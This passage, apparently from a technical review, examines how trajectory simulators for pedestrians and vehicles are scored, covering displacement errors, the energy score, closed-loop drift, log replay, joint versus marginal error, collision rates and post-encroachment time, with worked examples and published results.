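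The table also shows a weakness of the energy score. The simulator that sends half its pedestrians through a planter scores better than the one that sends 90% of them left. Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution ranks first, but it doesn't determine how the wrong ones rank. The energy score uses only distances between paths, so it doesn't account for obstacles such as the planter, and a developer still has to count collisions separately.

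Errors in how positions at different moments go together also add little to the score. Suppose the planter is long enough for the log to contain two positions beside it. Real people stay on one side. A faulty simulator chooses a side again at each position, so half of its pedestrians cross through the planter. Scored one position at a time, it ties with the faithful simulator at 0.5. Scoring whole trajectories separates them only slightly. If the distance between trajectories is the root-mean-square gap, which *Branch-JEPA* (2026) uses for its 60-step forecasts, the faulty simulator gets 0.60 instead of 0.5.

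Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) cites several studies that criticise the energy score as insensitive to wrong dependence between the parts of a forecast. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) defends the score, which was clearly the best in its simulation studies at separating good forecasts from bad ones in a standard significance test, but still advises reporting other scores beside it. That advice seems right for simulated people, since a pedestrian who keeps changing sides is an obvious failure but worsens the energy score by only 0.1 m.

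When the score is computed from a limited number of rollouts, the mean distance between rollouts must include only pairs of different rollouts. If the mean also includes each rollout's zero distance to itself, too little is subtracted. With 20 rollouts, this adds 0.025 m to the faithful simulator's score but only 0.009 m to the score of the simulator with 90% on the left. Zhou and colleagues show that the correct version has the same expected value for any number of rollouts above one, so extra rollouts only reduce noise.

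Forecasters have begun to use the energy score. Sun and colleagues introduced it for forecasts of several agents at once, and the two car models with nearly equal minADE scored 2.31 and 6.71 on it. Kay and colleagues made it the main measure for their wildlife benchmark. By that measure, most of the trained methods did better than a forecast that the animal would stay put, for animals that the models had trained on. *Branch-JEPA* reports the energy score alongside ADE and FDE, and treats neither kind of measure as a substitute for the other.

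### Recovering a known amount of variation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters when researchers tune a simulator. They used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a following driver's acceleration from speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. They added random noise to the acceleration to make the simulated driver vary. They generated drives with a noise intensity of 0.47, then tried to recover that value from a single drive by minimising different scores. They used 500 simulated runs for each score and repeated the experiment 50 times.

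| What the researchers minimised | Median estimate (true value 0.47) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the runs | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Squared error of the average run | 0.275 | 0.486 |
| Squared error of the closest run | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| Energy score | 0.382 | 0.221 |

Minimising the average error removed the noise completely, as the formula predicts. The error of the average run does not measure spread, so its estimates varied widely. Minimising the error of the closest run gave a median estimate of 0.13 with 20 runs and 0.24 with 2,000. The energy score gave the estimates closest to the true value, but they were still too low. Its median estimate rose to between 0.43 and 0.47 when Zhou and colleagues used two or more recorded drives.

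An exact likelihood calculation did better still, with a median of 0.468 and a much smaller range. It uses the model's formula for the probability of each acceleration. However, Zhou and colleagues gave it positions without measurement error and the true values of all the other settings, which a developer would not normally have.

The energy score was not the most accurate in every test. With measurement error added and all six settings of the model fitted together, its error for the noise setting was 44% in one test and 65% in another, against 76% to 99% for the other three scores. In a different model, where the random part was the time gap that the driver wants to keep, the energy score was off by 76% and 67%, while the error of the average run was off by only 35% and 48%. The average run contains information about the range of time gaps because widening that range also shifts the average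 path. The expected value of a strictly proper score is best only when the model's distribution matches the true one, but one drive may not contain enough information to identify that distribution.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the noisy model on real drivers. Eleven people each followed an automated car that repeated the same sequence of accelerating, cruising, braking and stopping. Each driver was supposed to complete 12 runs, and the data include 109 of the planned 132. The researchers tuned the model with one run left out, simulated a band that should contain 90% of the gaps between the cars, and checked it against the missing run. The bands contained 0.1% of the real gaps when the model was tuned on average error, 1.7% when it was tuned on the average run, 34% when it was tuned on the closest run and 42% when it was tuned on the energy score.

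So even the best simulator greatly underestimated the uncertainty. Part of the reason is that real drivers' deviations from the expected acceleration tended to last longer than the model's, with a correlation of 0.57 after five seconds compared with 0.22 in the model. No choice of score can fix that. The held-out energy scores of the two best methods were close, at 60.1 and 60.7. In this experiment, replacing average error mattered a great deal, much more than replacing the score based on the closest run.

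### How differently people act

The amount of human variation determines the lowest expected error a faithful simulator can achieve. This variation is hard to measure from ordinary logs because the same situation almost never occurs twice.

Zhou and colleagues used repeated drives to divide up the variance that the driving situation doesn't explain. They attribute 75.3% of it to lasting differences between drivers, such as how long a gap they keep, and 24.7% to differences between runs by the same driver. If a simulator were given each driver's exact following habits, the variance it had to reproduce would fall by about three quarters, and typical distances by about half. But most simulators receive only a second or so of history, which is too little to infer a driver's habits, so they can't predict either kind of variation.

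The two kinds of variation should look different in a rollout, though. A cautious driver should stay cautious throughout, while the rest of the variation should change from moment to moment. A simulator that redraws the driver's caution every tenth of a second would lose most of the difference between drivers, because the draws would average out.

These figures come from one site and one pair of vehicles, and the lead car's movements varied slightly from run to run. Following a car is also a narrow task that didn't require anyone to choose a side, yield or decide whether to cross.

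Liang and colleagues built the Forking Paths dataset by recreating seven scenes from real video in a 3D driving simulator. They chose 127 pedestrians who could plausibly have gone to several places. Human annotators watched the first five seconds, then took control of the pedestrian and steered naturally towards a given destination without colliding with anyone. The dataset contains 750 trajectories, and each pedestrian has an average of 5.9 trajectories and about three destinations.

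With several futures on record, a researcher can require a model to cover all of them. Liang and colleagues find the closest of 20 predictions to each human path and average the errors, a measure called minADE. This changed the ranking of models trained on the same real videos. Tested against the single recorded future in real video, *Social GAN* had an ADE of 30.4 pixels, worse than the 24.0 of a simple recurrent network. On Forking Paths, seen from the 45-degree cameras, *Social GAN* had a minADE of 187 pixels and the simple network 201. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring rule, since *Social GAN* could make 20 different predictions and the simple network made the same one 20 times. That variety reduced *Social GAN*'s error against several futures, although it had increased its error against one.

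Forking Paths shows a range of things people might do, but not how often they do them. The researchers chose the destinations and picked scenes where a choice existed. The annotators also steered a figure on a screen, among pedestrians who followed recorded paths and could not react. The share of annotators who went to each destination is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real pedestrians who would go there.

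We can bound a faithful simulator's ADE even without repeated recordings. Suppose a single-path prediction has an average error of $e$ on a dataset. The distance between a simulated person and the logged one is at most the sum of their distances from the predicted path. If simulated and real people behave alike, both of those distances are $e$ on average. A faithful simulator's expected ADE for one rollout is therefore at most $2e$, provided the simulator has at least the information that went into the prediction. Its expected ADE is also at least as high as the error of the best possible single path.

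The constant-velocity rule had an ADE of 0.39 m on the ETH and UCY scenes, so a faithful simulator should have an ADE of no more than about 0.78 m on the same data. A simulator with an ADE of 1.5 m would clearly not be behaving like those pedestrians. An ADE of 0.5 m would not settle whether a simulator behaves like them, because even the constant-velocity rule has a lower ADE.

### Whether goals and context settle the matter

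A defender of ADE can reply that the example leaves out the reasons real pedestrians have for choosing a side. One might be heading for a shop on the left, and another might have seen a cyclist coming on the right. If the simulator had this information, its pedestrian would usually choose the same side as the logged person, and the variation that inflates ADE would mostly disappear.

This is correct but incomplete. The variance in the formula is what remains after the simulator has used all its information, and better information reduces it on average. If people's goals and surroundings fully determined their behaviour, a faithful simulator given that information would have an ADE of zero.

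But any variation that remains still counts against the faithful simulator. Suppose 90% of people heading for the shop on the left pass the planter on the left, and the simulator is given their destination. The faithful simulator's mean distance for these people falls from 1 m to 0.36 m, but a simulator that sends all of them left gets 0.20 m, whereas the two were tied before. The faithful simulator's mean squared error is still exactly twice that of the average path.

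The repeated drives are the best available test of how much variation remains under the same conditions. The task, the road and the lead car's programme were the same each time, and a quarter of the variance remained even when comparing drives by the same person. The evidence for pedestrians is weaker, though the networks that Schöller and colleagues tested did not predict better even when given the neighbours' true future positions.

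Igl and colleagues tested goals for simulated cars by having their simulator propose a route for each car and then drive along it. This lowered the ADE of the behavioural-cloning version from 5.80 m to 5.18 m over ten seconds. Most of the error remained, but the simulator had to predict the route, so the experiment doesn't show how much a known goal would lower ADE. Supplying the logged driver's actual route would probably lower it further, partly because the route reveals where the logged car went.

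## Displacement error when the simulator runs on its own output

In a closed-loop rollout, each action changes what the program observes next, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains for driving software. ADE therefore combines an agent's first mistakes with their later effects.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulated car adds 1 cm of sideways error every tenth of a second, always in the same direction. If $x_t$ is its distance from the logged path after $t$ steps, in centimetres, then

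$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + 1, \qquad x_0 = 0,$$

where $g$ describes how the car responds to being off the path already. A driver who steers back has a $g$ below 1.

| Response to being off the path | After one step | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back ($g$ = 0.9) | 1 cm | 9 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Ignores it ($g$ = 1) | 1 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm |
| Makes it worse ($g$ = 1.05) | 1 cm | 33 cm | 1.2 m | 9.7 m |

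All three cars have the same error after one step, so they get the same score on a test that always starts from the logged path and measures error only one step ahead.

Behavioural cloning tends to produce the third kind of car. People rarely drive half a metre from their usual line, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back to it, and the model's predictions there are unreliable. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the model later encounters covariate shift.

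In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a small model by behavioural cloning on the Waymo data, then trained it further on its own rollouts, penalising collisions and distance from the log. Its ADE over eight seconds fell from 6.33 m to 2.44 m, which gives an idea of how much error running on its own output had caused. Before the extra training, its ADE was not much lower than the 7.92 m for cars that kept a constant velocity.

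Drift probably accounts for much, but not all, of the 3.9 m that the extra training removed. Penalising distance from the log also lowers ADE by making the rollouts less varied. Before the extra training, the model's average ADE over 32 rollouts was 3.2 m higher than its minADE. Afterwards the difference was only 0.6 m, so the rollouts had probably become much more alike.

Other agents can also turn a small error into a large one, even if everybody behaves sensibly.

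1. In the log, a driver waits at a junction for one second, then turns in front of an oncoming car at 5 m/s.
2. The simulated driver hesitates for an extra half second.
3. The oncoming car is now too close, so the simulated driver lets it pass and sets off 3.5 seconds later than the logged driver did.
4. The driver behind has to wait as well.

After eight seconds, the simulated car is 17.5 m behind the logged one, and its ADE is 11.6 m. If it had turned immediately after hesitating, its ADE would have been 2.1 m, but it might have caused a crash. More than four fifths of the error therefore comes from a sensible decision to wait. The driver behind it may have an equally large error without having made any mistake.

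An ADE of 11.6 m could also come from a car that slowly drifted off the road. To find out whether drift or the half-second hesitation caused the error, a developer could rerun the scene without the hesitation and see whether the rest of the error disappears.

### What restarting from the log hides

Researchers can limit this growth by putting every agent back on its logged position every few seconds. The third car in the table would end up almost 10 m off the path without restarts, but restarting every two seconds would keep its error to 33 cm or less, which would look like slightly careless driving. Restarts make ADE easier to interpret because errors have less time to grow and other agents have less time to react. But a developer testing driving software for several minutes needs to know how the agents behave without restarts.

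NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving software, scores a single four-second trajectory from each starting point. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drives slightly too slowly. It might lose about 2% of its progress score over four seconds. On a long route, the same slowness could make it miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. The paper calls this a "snowball effect" and suggests it as one reason programs that do well on NAVSIM sometimes do badly on longer drives.

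In *VectorWorld*, a simple rule-based car completed 91.0% of 200 m drives but only 47.6% of 1,000 m drives. If every 200 m stretch had been equally hard and independent of the one before, it would have completed about 62% of the longer drives. Accumulating errors could explain the shortfall, but the simulator also had to generate new road during the longer drives, which may have made them harder.

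### Log replay has no displacement error

A low displacement error is not enough to show that simulated agents behave like people. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of log replay, which always has zero displacement error even though the replayed agents don't react to anyone.

Agents that replay a recording can't react to changes in the simulation. This isn't apparent while everyone follows the recording, because the logged paths already include people's reactions to one another. It becomes apparent when a new vehicle enters the scene or new software takes over a recorded vehicle. Montali and colleagues use the term "pose divergence" for the difference between what the automated car did in the log and what it does in the simulation. As this difference grows, the other agents' recorded movements suit the situation less.

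Suppose the automated car drove at a steady 14 m/s in the log, with another car 21 m behind it at the same speed. A more cautious version of the software detects something ahead and brakes at 3 m/s². A real driver behind would brake too. The replayed car keeps going at 14 m/s and hits the automated car 3.7 seconds later, at a relative speed of 11 m/s (40 km/h). The test counts this as a collision, and the developer may conclude that the cautious software is more dangerous than the old version.

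Replay can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe. Wang, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes and narrowly cuts in front of another. The second car is replayed, so it carries on as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve into someone else.

Learned driving models can also do worse among replayed cars. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive in Singapore by having them practise with copies of themselves, and also tested single cars in replayed traffic. The cars reached their goals less often there than among copies. The researchers attribute this to the replayed cars' failure to adjust, which merging and giving way had relied on among copies.

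Replay is still used as a reference because nobody can rerun the real street with different software. Peng and colleagues ranked 64 versions of a simple planner by how well each drove among their simulated agents, then compared that ranking with the one from log replay. Fine-tuning the agents raised the rank correlation only from 0.845 to 0.866 for a larger model and from 0.859 to 0.865 for the smaller one. Rankings from the learned simulators correlated more closely with one another, at 0.91 or higher. Peng and colleagues chose replay as the most neutral reference, but they had called it a poor choice for simulated agents, so slightly better agreement with it is weak evidence of realism.

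Replacing ADE with another comparison to the log does not necessarily solve the problem, because the logged paths also had the highest realism score of those compared, 0.722.

### Agents that know where they will end up

Many simulators give each agent the logged person's final position and reward the agent for reaching it. This keeps FDE low by construction, because FDE measures how far from that position the agent ends up.

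Suppose a logged driver waits three seconds at a junction for another car to cross, then covers 50 m in the next five seconds. A simulated driver given only the endpoint and the time limit drives there at a steady 6.25 m/s, without stopping for the other car. Its FDE is zero. Its ADE is 9.4 m, which shows a difference from the log, but a simulated driver who waited one second too long at the junction would also have an ADE above zero.

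An endpoint can also reveal things that the agent cannot see. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) mentions simulated drivers whose goal is to stop in the middle of a highway. Often the logged driver had stopped behind a queue that the recording car did not detect. An agent that stops there appears to have reacted to traffic, although it has only driven to its assigned goal.

*Nocturne* is an early driving benchmark built from the Waymo recordings. Each simulated driver sees a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 m long, and has eight seconds to reach the logged driver's final position. Vinitsky and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They rewarded the program for reaching the goal and for getting closer to the target position, speed and heading, but not for following the human path.

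| Method | ADE | FDE | Vehicles that collided | Vehicles that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0 m | 0 m | 4.9% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.1 m | 6.1 m | 20.3% | 71.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.6 m | 9.2 m | 38.2% | 25.3% |

Collisions here include hitting the edge of the road. Some replayed vehicles probably collide because of mapping errors, since about 3% of vehicles in the data cross an edge that the map marks as impassable.

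The program that was not trained to copy people stayed closer to their paths than the one that was. This doesn't show that it had learned to drive as people do, because, as Vinitsky and colleagues warn, the low error may only mean that most of the scenes have "unique optima". If there is only one sensible way to reach an endpoint in eight seconds, any competent driver will take roughly the logged path. The comparison is also unfair to behavioural cloning, which had 600 training updates, while the other program trained for three billion simulated steps.

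About a quarter of the vehicles had a logged path that crossed another vehicle's path. As the number of crossings increased, collisions rose sharply and fewer vehicles reached their goals. The average ADE therefore mostly describes vehicles without crossing traffic, for which the programs did best. One vehicle in five had a collision, even though an ADE of 3.1 m looks respectable for eight seconds of driving.

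Wang, Rahmani and colleagues also give each car a goal, and count the drive as a success if the car comes within 2 m of it in nine seconds. Their proposal to read closed-loop ADE as similarity avoids treating every departure from the log as a mistake. Their results show that the similarity is limited to position:

| Measure in Singapore | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | about 9 m | about 7 m |
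| Overall realism score | 0.68 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Staying on the road, as people do | 0.55 | above 0.87 |
| Speed, acceleration and turning | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Drives that failed after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |

The lower three rows show what happened better than ADE does. The cars stopped leaving the road, which probably accounts for much of the fall in ADE, but their speeds and accelerations became less like those of human drivers. Anyone who read only the ADE would have concluded that the cars had become more human-like overall.

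Comparing simulators by ADE is fair only if all the agents have the same information about their goals. A simple baseline, such as a car that follows the road to the logged endpoint at a constant speed, should have that information too.

### Whether open-loop error predicts closed-loop driving

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers of driving software want to know whether low open-loop error predicts good driving. Several groups have tested this, mostly by measuring whether a program completes its route safely rather than whether it drives like a person. Their results are still relevant because a simulated driver that cannot recover from its own errors will not behave like a person for long.

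Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. They tested each network at several points in its training. For the open-loop test, they measured how much the network's steering differed from an automated expert's on recorded drives. For the closed-loop test, they let the network steer on 25 trips and counted how many it completed.

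In a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, the correlation between squared steering error and success had a strength of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one finished most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the results with the worst open-loop scores, which probably weakened the correlation by narrowing the range of errors.

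Also measuring steering error on images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees when it is heading off course, so the test also covers whether the network would steer back. In the drift example, this corresponds to measuring $g$ as well as the 1 cm error.

Displacement error may predict closed-loop success better than steering error does. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converts predicted steering, throttle and braking into paths. Errors in these paths tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the individual controls did.

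Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on nuPlan, a large set of real driving recordings with a simulator. They found that open-loop and closed-loop results were misaligned, and that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the learned planners in closed-loop driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that learned planners did better in nuPlan's open-loop tests and a rule-based planner did better in its closed-loop tests. It adds that the other simulated cars followed similar rules, which may have given the rule-based planner an unfair advantage.

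For programs that predict what other road users will do, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) attributes the mismatch to a "dynamics gap". On the road, unlike in a recording, the program's predictions affect how the automated car drives, which changes the situation the program has to predict next. The paper argues that improving the error measure will not help much unless the test includes this effect.

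#### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Jiang and colleagues used published results for seven planners to compare displacement error with a closed-loop driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of values they print give −0.14. Both values mean that planners with lower errors tended to drive better, but neither is distinguishable from chance. With only seven planners, the correlation would have to be almost 0.8 in size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so these data do not rule out a relationship.

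The overall NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It also uses four-second open-loop trajectories, but it scores them on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress instead of distance from the log. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

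A developer may be able to trust ADE more when comparing versions of the same model than when choosing between different models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite 2025 work at Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one type of model grew, although the relationship did not hold across different types. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one planner and found a negative correlation between open-loop displacement and closed-loop performance. If the paper used the raw error, versions closer to the log drove better. However, better open-loop collision scores accompanied worse driving, which the paper suggests is because replayed cars do not react.

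Other researchers are trying to build better open-loop tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no detailed information about surrounding road users. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) scores forecasters on accuracy and on whether they cover the directions a neighbouring vehicle might take, and weights the two by how critical the situation is. In closed-loop tests, this score reflected the automated car's driving performance better than traditional error measures did.

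### Trading displacement error against collisions

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment that shows when ADE and safety improve together and when they don't. During fine-tuning, each simulated agent received the reward

$$r_t = -\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert - \lambda C_t$$

at every step, where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent is in a collision and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda$ = 2, a step spent in a collision costs as much as being 2 m from the log. They fine-tuned the small model with four values of $\lambda$. The collision score is part of the Waymo realism score, and higher is better.

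| Collision weight $\lambda$ | ADE | Collision score | Overall realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.33 m | 0.544 | 0.490 |
| 0 | 2.41 m | 0.834 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 2.44 m | 0.863 | 0.597 |
| 5 | 2.84 m | 0.844 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 3.06 m | 0.831 | 0.594 |

Rewarding agents only for staying near the log, with no penalty for colliding, raised the collision score from 0.544 to 0.834, about nine tenths of the largest gain. Logged drivers seldom collide, so agents that all stay near their logged paths seldom collide either. A lower ADE can therefore indicate better driving when drift is the main problem.

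With drift reduced, ADE became a poor guide for choosing between versions. A weight of 2 improved the collision score further but made ADE 3 cm worse. Higher weights made ADE much worse and also lowered the collision score. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the model gets useful feedback on displacement at every step, whereas collisions are rare and provide a noisier signal. Of the four fine-tuned versions, the one with the lowest ADE also had the lowest realism score, although the four scores differ by at most 0.007.

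The gap is wider between different models. MVTE, which won the 2023 Waymo contest, had an ADE of 3.86 m, compared with 2.43 m for Peng and colleagues' larger fine-tuned model. But MVTE had a higher realism score (0.645 vs. 0.608) and a slightly lower minADE (1.67 m vs. 1.71 m). Its rollouts probably varied more, which would explain its higher ADE.

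## Agents together: joint error, collisions and measures of interaction

Taking the lowest error among several rollouts causes a further problem in scenes with more than one agent. Each agent's closest match may come from a different rollout, and the matched movements may be impossible together.

Suppose a simulator produces $K$ rollouts of a scene with $N$ agents, and let $e_n^{(k)}$ be the ADE of agent $n$ in rollout $k$. Researchers can combine these errors in two ways:

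$$\text{marginal minADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{k}\, e_n^{(k)}, \qquad \text{joint ADE} = \min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n^{(k)}.$$

Marginal minADE takes each agent's lowest ADE across the rollouts and averages these values over the agents. Joint ADE averages over the agents within each rollout and takes the lowest of these averages. Marginal minFDE and joint FDE are calculated the same way, but from the distance at the last step. The joint error is never lower than the marginal one, and the two are equal when there is only one rollout.

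Early forecasting contests mostly asked for predictions of individual agents, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, so their measures scored each agent separately. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, a 2025 review, finds that papers still report per-agent errors most often and warns that these errors may hide inconsistencies between agents.

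### Two people on a pavement

Suppose Ann walks north along a pavement and Ben walks south towards her. In the log, both keep to their right, so Ann passes on the east side and Ben on the west. The two sides are 1 m apart. A simulator produces two rollouts.

| Rollout | Ann | Ben | Ann's ADE | Ben's ADE | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | East | 0 m | 1 m | 0.5 m | They walk into each other |
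| 2 | West | West | 1 m | 0 m | 0.5 m | They walk into each other |

Ann's path is perfect in rollout 1 and Ben's is perfect in rollout 2, so the marginal minADE is zero, even though they collide in both rollouts. The joint ADE is 0.5 m.

Joint ADE is still a displacement error. Suppose that in a third rollout Ann goes west and Ben goes east. They pass each other safely, as two people who both keep left would, but each is 1 m from the log. The average error is therefore 1 m, twice that of either rollout in which they collide.

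*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) instead measures how well a forecast preserves the vehicles' positions relative to one another. This measure doesn't penalize two friends for setting off together a second late, because they are still in the right places relative to each other. But it gives a collision between Ann and Ben a smaller error than a pass on the wrong side. Ann passes 1 m east of Ben in the log and 1 m west of him in the third rollout, so their relative position is off by 2 m there, compared with 1 m when they collide.

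### Joint error in published models

Weng and colleagues brought joint error from vehicle forecasting to pedestrians in 2023. They re-evaluated seven forecasters on the ETH and UCY scenes, with 20 predictions for each situation, and found that joint errors were often about twice the marginal ones. Five of the seven show how much the ratio varied:

| Model | Marginal minADE | Joint ADE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
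| MemoNet | 0.219 m | 0.428 m | 1.95 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.384 m | 1.65 |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m | 0.408 m | 1.53 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 m | 0.445 m | 1.41 |
| Social GAN | 0.528 m | 0.589 m | 1.12 |

MemoNet had the lowest marginal error of the seven, but its joint error was higher than AgentFormer's and View Vertically's. In Weng and colleagues' plots, its predictions contain many collisions, and people standing in a group sometimes walk off in different directions.

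Poor interaction explains at most part of the gap between the two errors, because with 20 rollouts and $N$ people, marginal minADE is the best of $20^N$ combinations, while joint ADE is the best of 20. MemoNet's error rose from 0.410 m (marginal) to 0.499 m (joint) in the sparse ETH scene, and from 0.244 m to 0.686 m in the crowded university scene.

A perfect simulator would also show a gap between marginal and joint minimum error, even when nobody interacts. Suppose 25 people, far apart from one another, each pass a planter like the one in the earlier example, and half of all people go each way. Over 20 rollouts of a perfect simulator, the marginal minimum error is again practically zero. But even the best single rollout has about eight people on the wrong side, each 2 m from their logged position, so the joint minimum error is about 0.63 m. Joint errors are therefore only comparable between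 simulators tested on the same scenes with the same number of rollouts.

Weng and colleagues also trained AgentFormer to lower joint error. Its joint ADE fell by 7%, from 0.384 m to 0.357 m, while its marginal minADE rose from 0.233 m to 0.245 m. They prefer the retrained model because its predictions look more natural. The original often predicted that standing people would walk off, although only 5.5% of the pedestrians in these recordings start from a standstill. Uhlemann and colleagues had found the same fault in all the learned models they tested. Weng and colleagues say it occurs because marginal training doesn't penalise unlikely predictions. A model can show somebody setting off in a few of its 20 attempts without making the others less accurate.

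Weng and colleagues report that collisions also fell, by 16%, although they had not trained the model to avoid them. The evidence for this is less clear than it should be, because the caption and header of their main collision table list its two rates in opposite orders. One rate is averaged over all 20 predictions, and the other is for the prediction with the lowest joint ADE. One fell from 0.063 to 0.054 and the other rose from 0.148 to 0.159. Two other tables in the paper identify the falling rate as the average over all predictions, which supports the claim. But that means the prediction closest to the log had more collisions than the average prediction, and they argue that it should have fewer. The recorded pedestrians had a rate of 0.005, so the retrained model's pedestrians still collided about ten times as often as real ones.

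Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) applied the same training idea to cars in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate*. Their model produced six versions of each scene, and they corrected only the version with the lowest total endpoint error. They too report fewer collisions than with the model they started from.

Joint error can rise even when marginal error falls. *SRA* (2026) describes an add-on for forecasting models and tests it on recordings of ball games. With one model on American football data, the add-on lowered the players' marginal errors but raised joint ADE from 0.581 to 0.603, and this happened in all three evaluation runs. On basketball and soccer data, joint ADE fell.

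### Counting collisions

A collision rate needs no comparison with the log, so it looks simpler than joint error, but papers define it in different ways. Suppose ten pedestrians walk for 12 time steps and two of them touch once.

| What the rate counts | Used in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with at least one collision | *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* | 100% |
| Agents that collide | Weng and colleagues | 20% |
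| Pairs of agents at each time step | *VISTA* | 0.19% |

*VISTA* (2025), a pedestrian forecasting paper, averages collisions over all pairs of people and all moments, so a crowd in which many people never come near one another has a very low collision rate. The rate per scene has the opposite problem, since one collision in a scene of 100 people counts as much as one in a scene of two.

The distance that counts as a collision also varies. Weng and colleagues use 0.2 m between pedestrians. *BEVTraj* (2025), which forecasts vehicles, uses 1.0 m for one of its rates and 1.6 m over two consecutive frames for another. If those distances are between the vehicles' centres, two cars side by side could overlap and still not count as colliding under the 1.0 m rule, because most cars are wider than that. Applied to pedestrians, the same rule would count two friends walking 0.6 m apart as constantly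 colliding.

Simulated agents can also easily achieve a low collision rate without behaving like people. Agents that never move don't collide unless they start in contact, and pedestrians who wait until the road is empty before stepping off the kerb don't collide either. Joint ADE penalises agents that stay put, so the two measures are more useful together than separately.

Real people sometimes touch, so a collision rate of zero is not always the right target. *SRA* leaves out collision rate because contact is a normal part of basketball, soccer and football, and a model that predicted it correctly would score worse. Pedestrians in a dense crowd also brush against each other. Researchers should compare the simulated collision rate with the rate in the recordings, using the same definition for both. This comparison also allows for tracking errors that make real people seem to overlap.

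### Time and order at a crossing

A collision rate also can't distinguish a comfortable encounter from a near miss. Traffic researchers have several measures that can, and most of them use time as well as distance.

- **Minimum distance** is the smallest distance between two agents at the same moment.
- **Time to collision** is the time until they would collide if both kept their present velocity. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed.
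- **Post-encroachment time (PET)** is the time between one agent leaving a conflict point and the other reaching it.
- **Passing order** is who goes through the conflict point first.
- **Gap acceptance** is how often people cross or merge in front of an approaching vehicle, given how many seconds away it is.
- **Yielding** is whether an agent slows or stops to let another go first.

Time to collision can miss danger when the gap between agents isn't shrinking. If one car follows another 10 m behind and both drive at 20 m/s, their time to collision is infinite, but their time gap, which is the distance divided by the follower's speed, is only half a second.

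Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses it to assess automated vehicles at intersections and roundabouts and around pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose Ann and Ben walk at 1.4 m/s on paths that cross at a right angle. In the log, Ann reaches the crossing point after 2.0 seconds and Ben after 2.6. If we treat both as points, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.6 seconds, during which each of them walks 0.84 m. A simulator might get their timing wrong in several ways.

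| Rollout | Average ADE | Who goes first | PET | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 m | Ann | 0.6 s | 0.59 m |
| Both 0.6 s late | 0.84 m | Ann | 0.6 s | 0.59 m |
| Ann 0.6 s late, Ben 0.6 s early | 0.84 m | Ben | 0.6 s | 0.59 m |
| Only Ann 0.6 s late | 0.42 m | Neither | 0 s | 0 m |

A shift of less than a metre reverses whether Ann or Ben goes first. Average displacement error (ADE) is the same whether the order is right or wrong, and it is lowest in the rollout where they collide. Post-encroachment time (PET) and minimum distance detect the collision but not the reversal, because neither depends on who went first. PET would also detect the reversal if it were given a sign, positive when Ann goes first and negative when Ben does.

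Time to collision would not detect the encounter in the log. If Ann and Ben collide only when their centres come within half a metre of each other, they are never on a collision course, even though they pass only 0.59 m apart.

PET depends on the size of the conflict area. If it is a square half a metre wide instead of a point, Ann leaves it later and Ben enters it earlier, and the PET in the log falls from 0.6 to 0.24 seconds. Researchers can compare a simulator's PETs with real ones only if they draw the area in the same place and at the same size for both.

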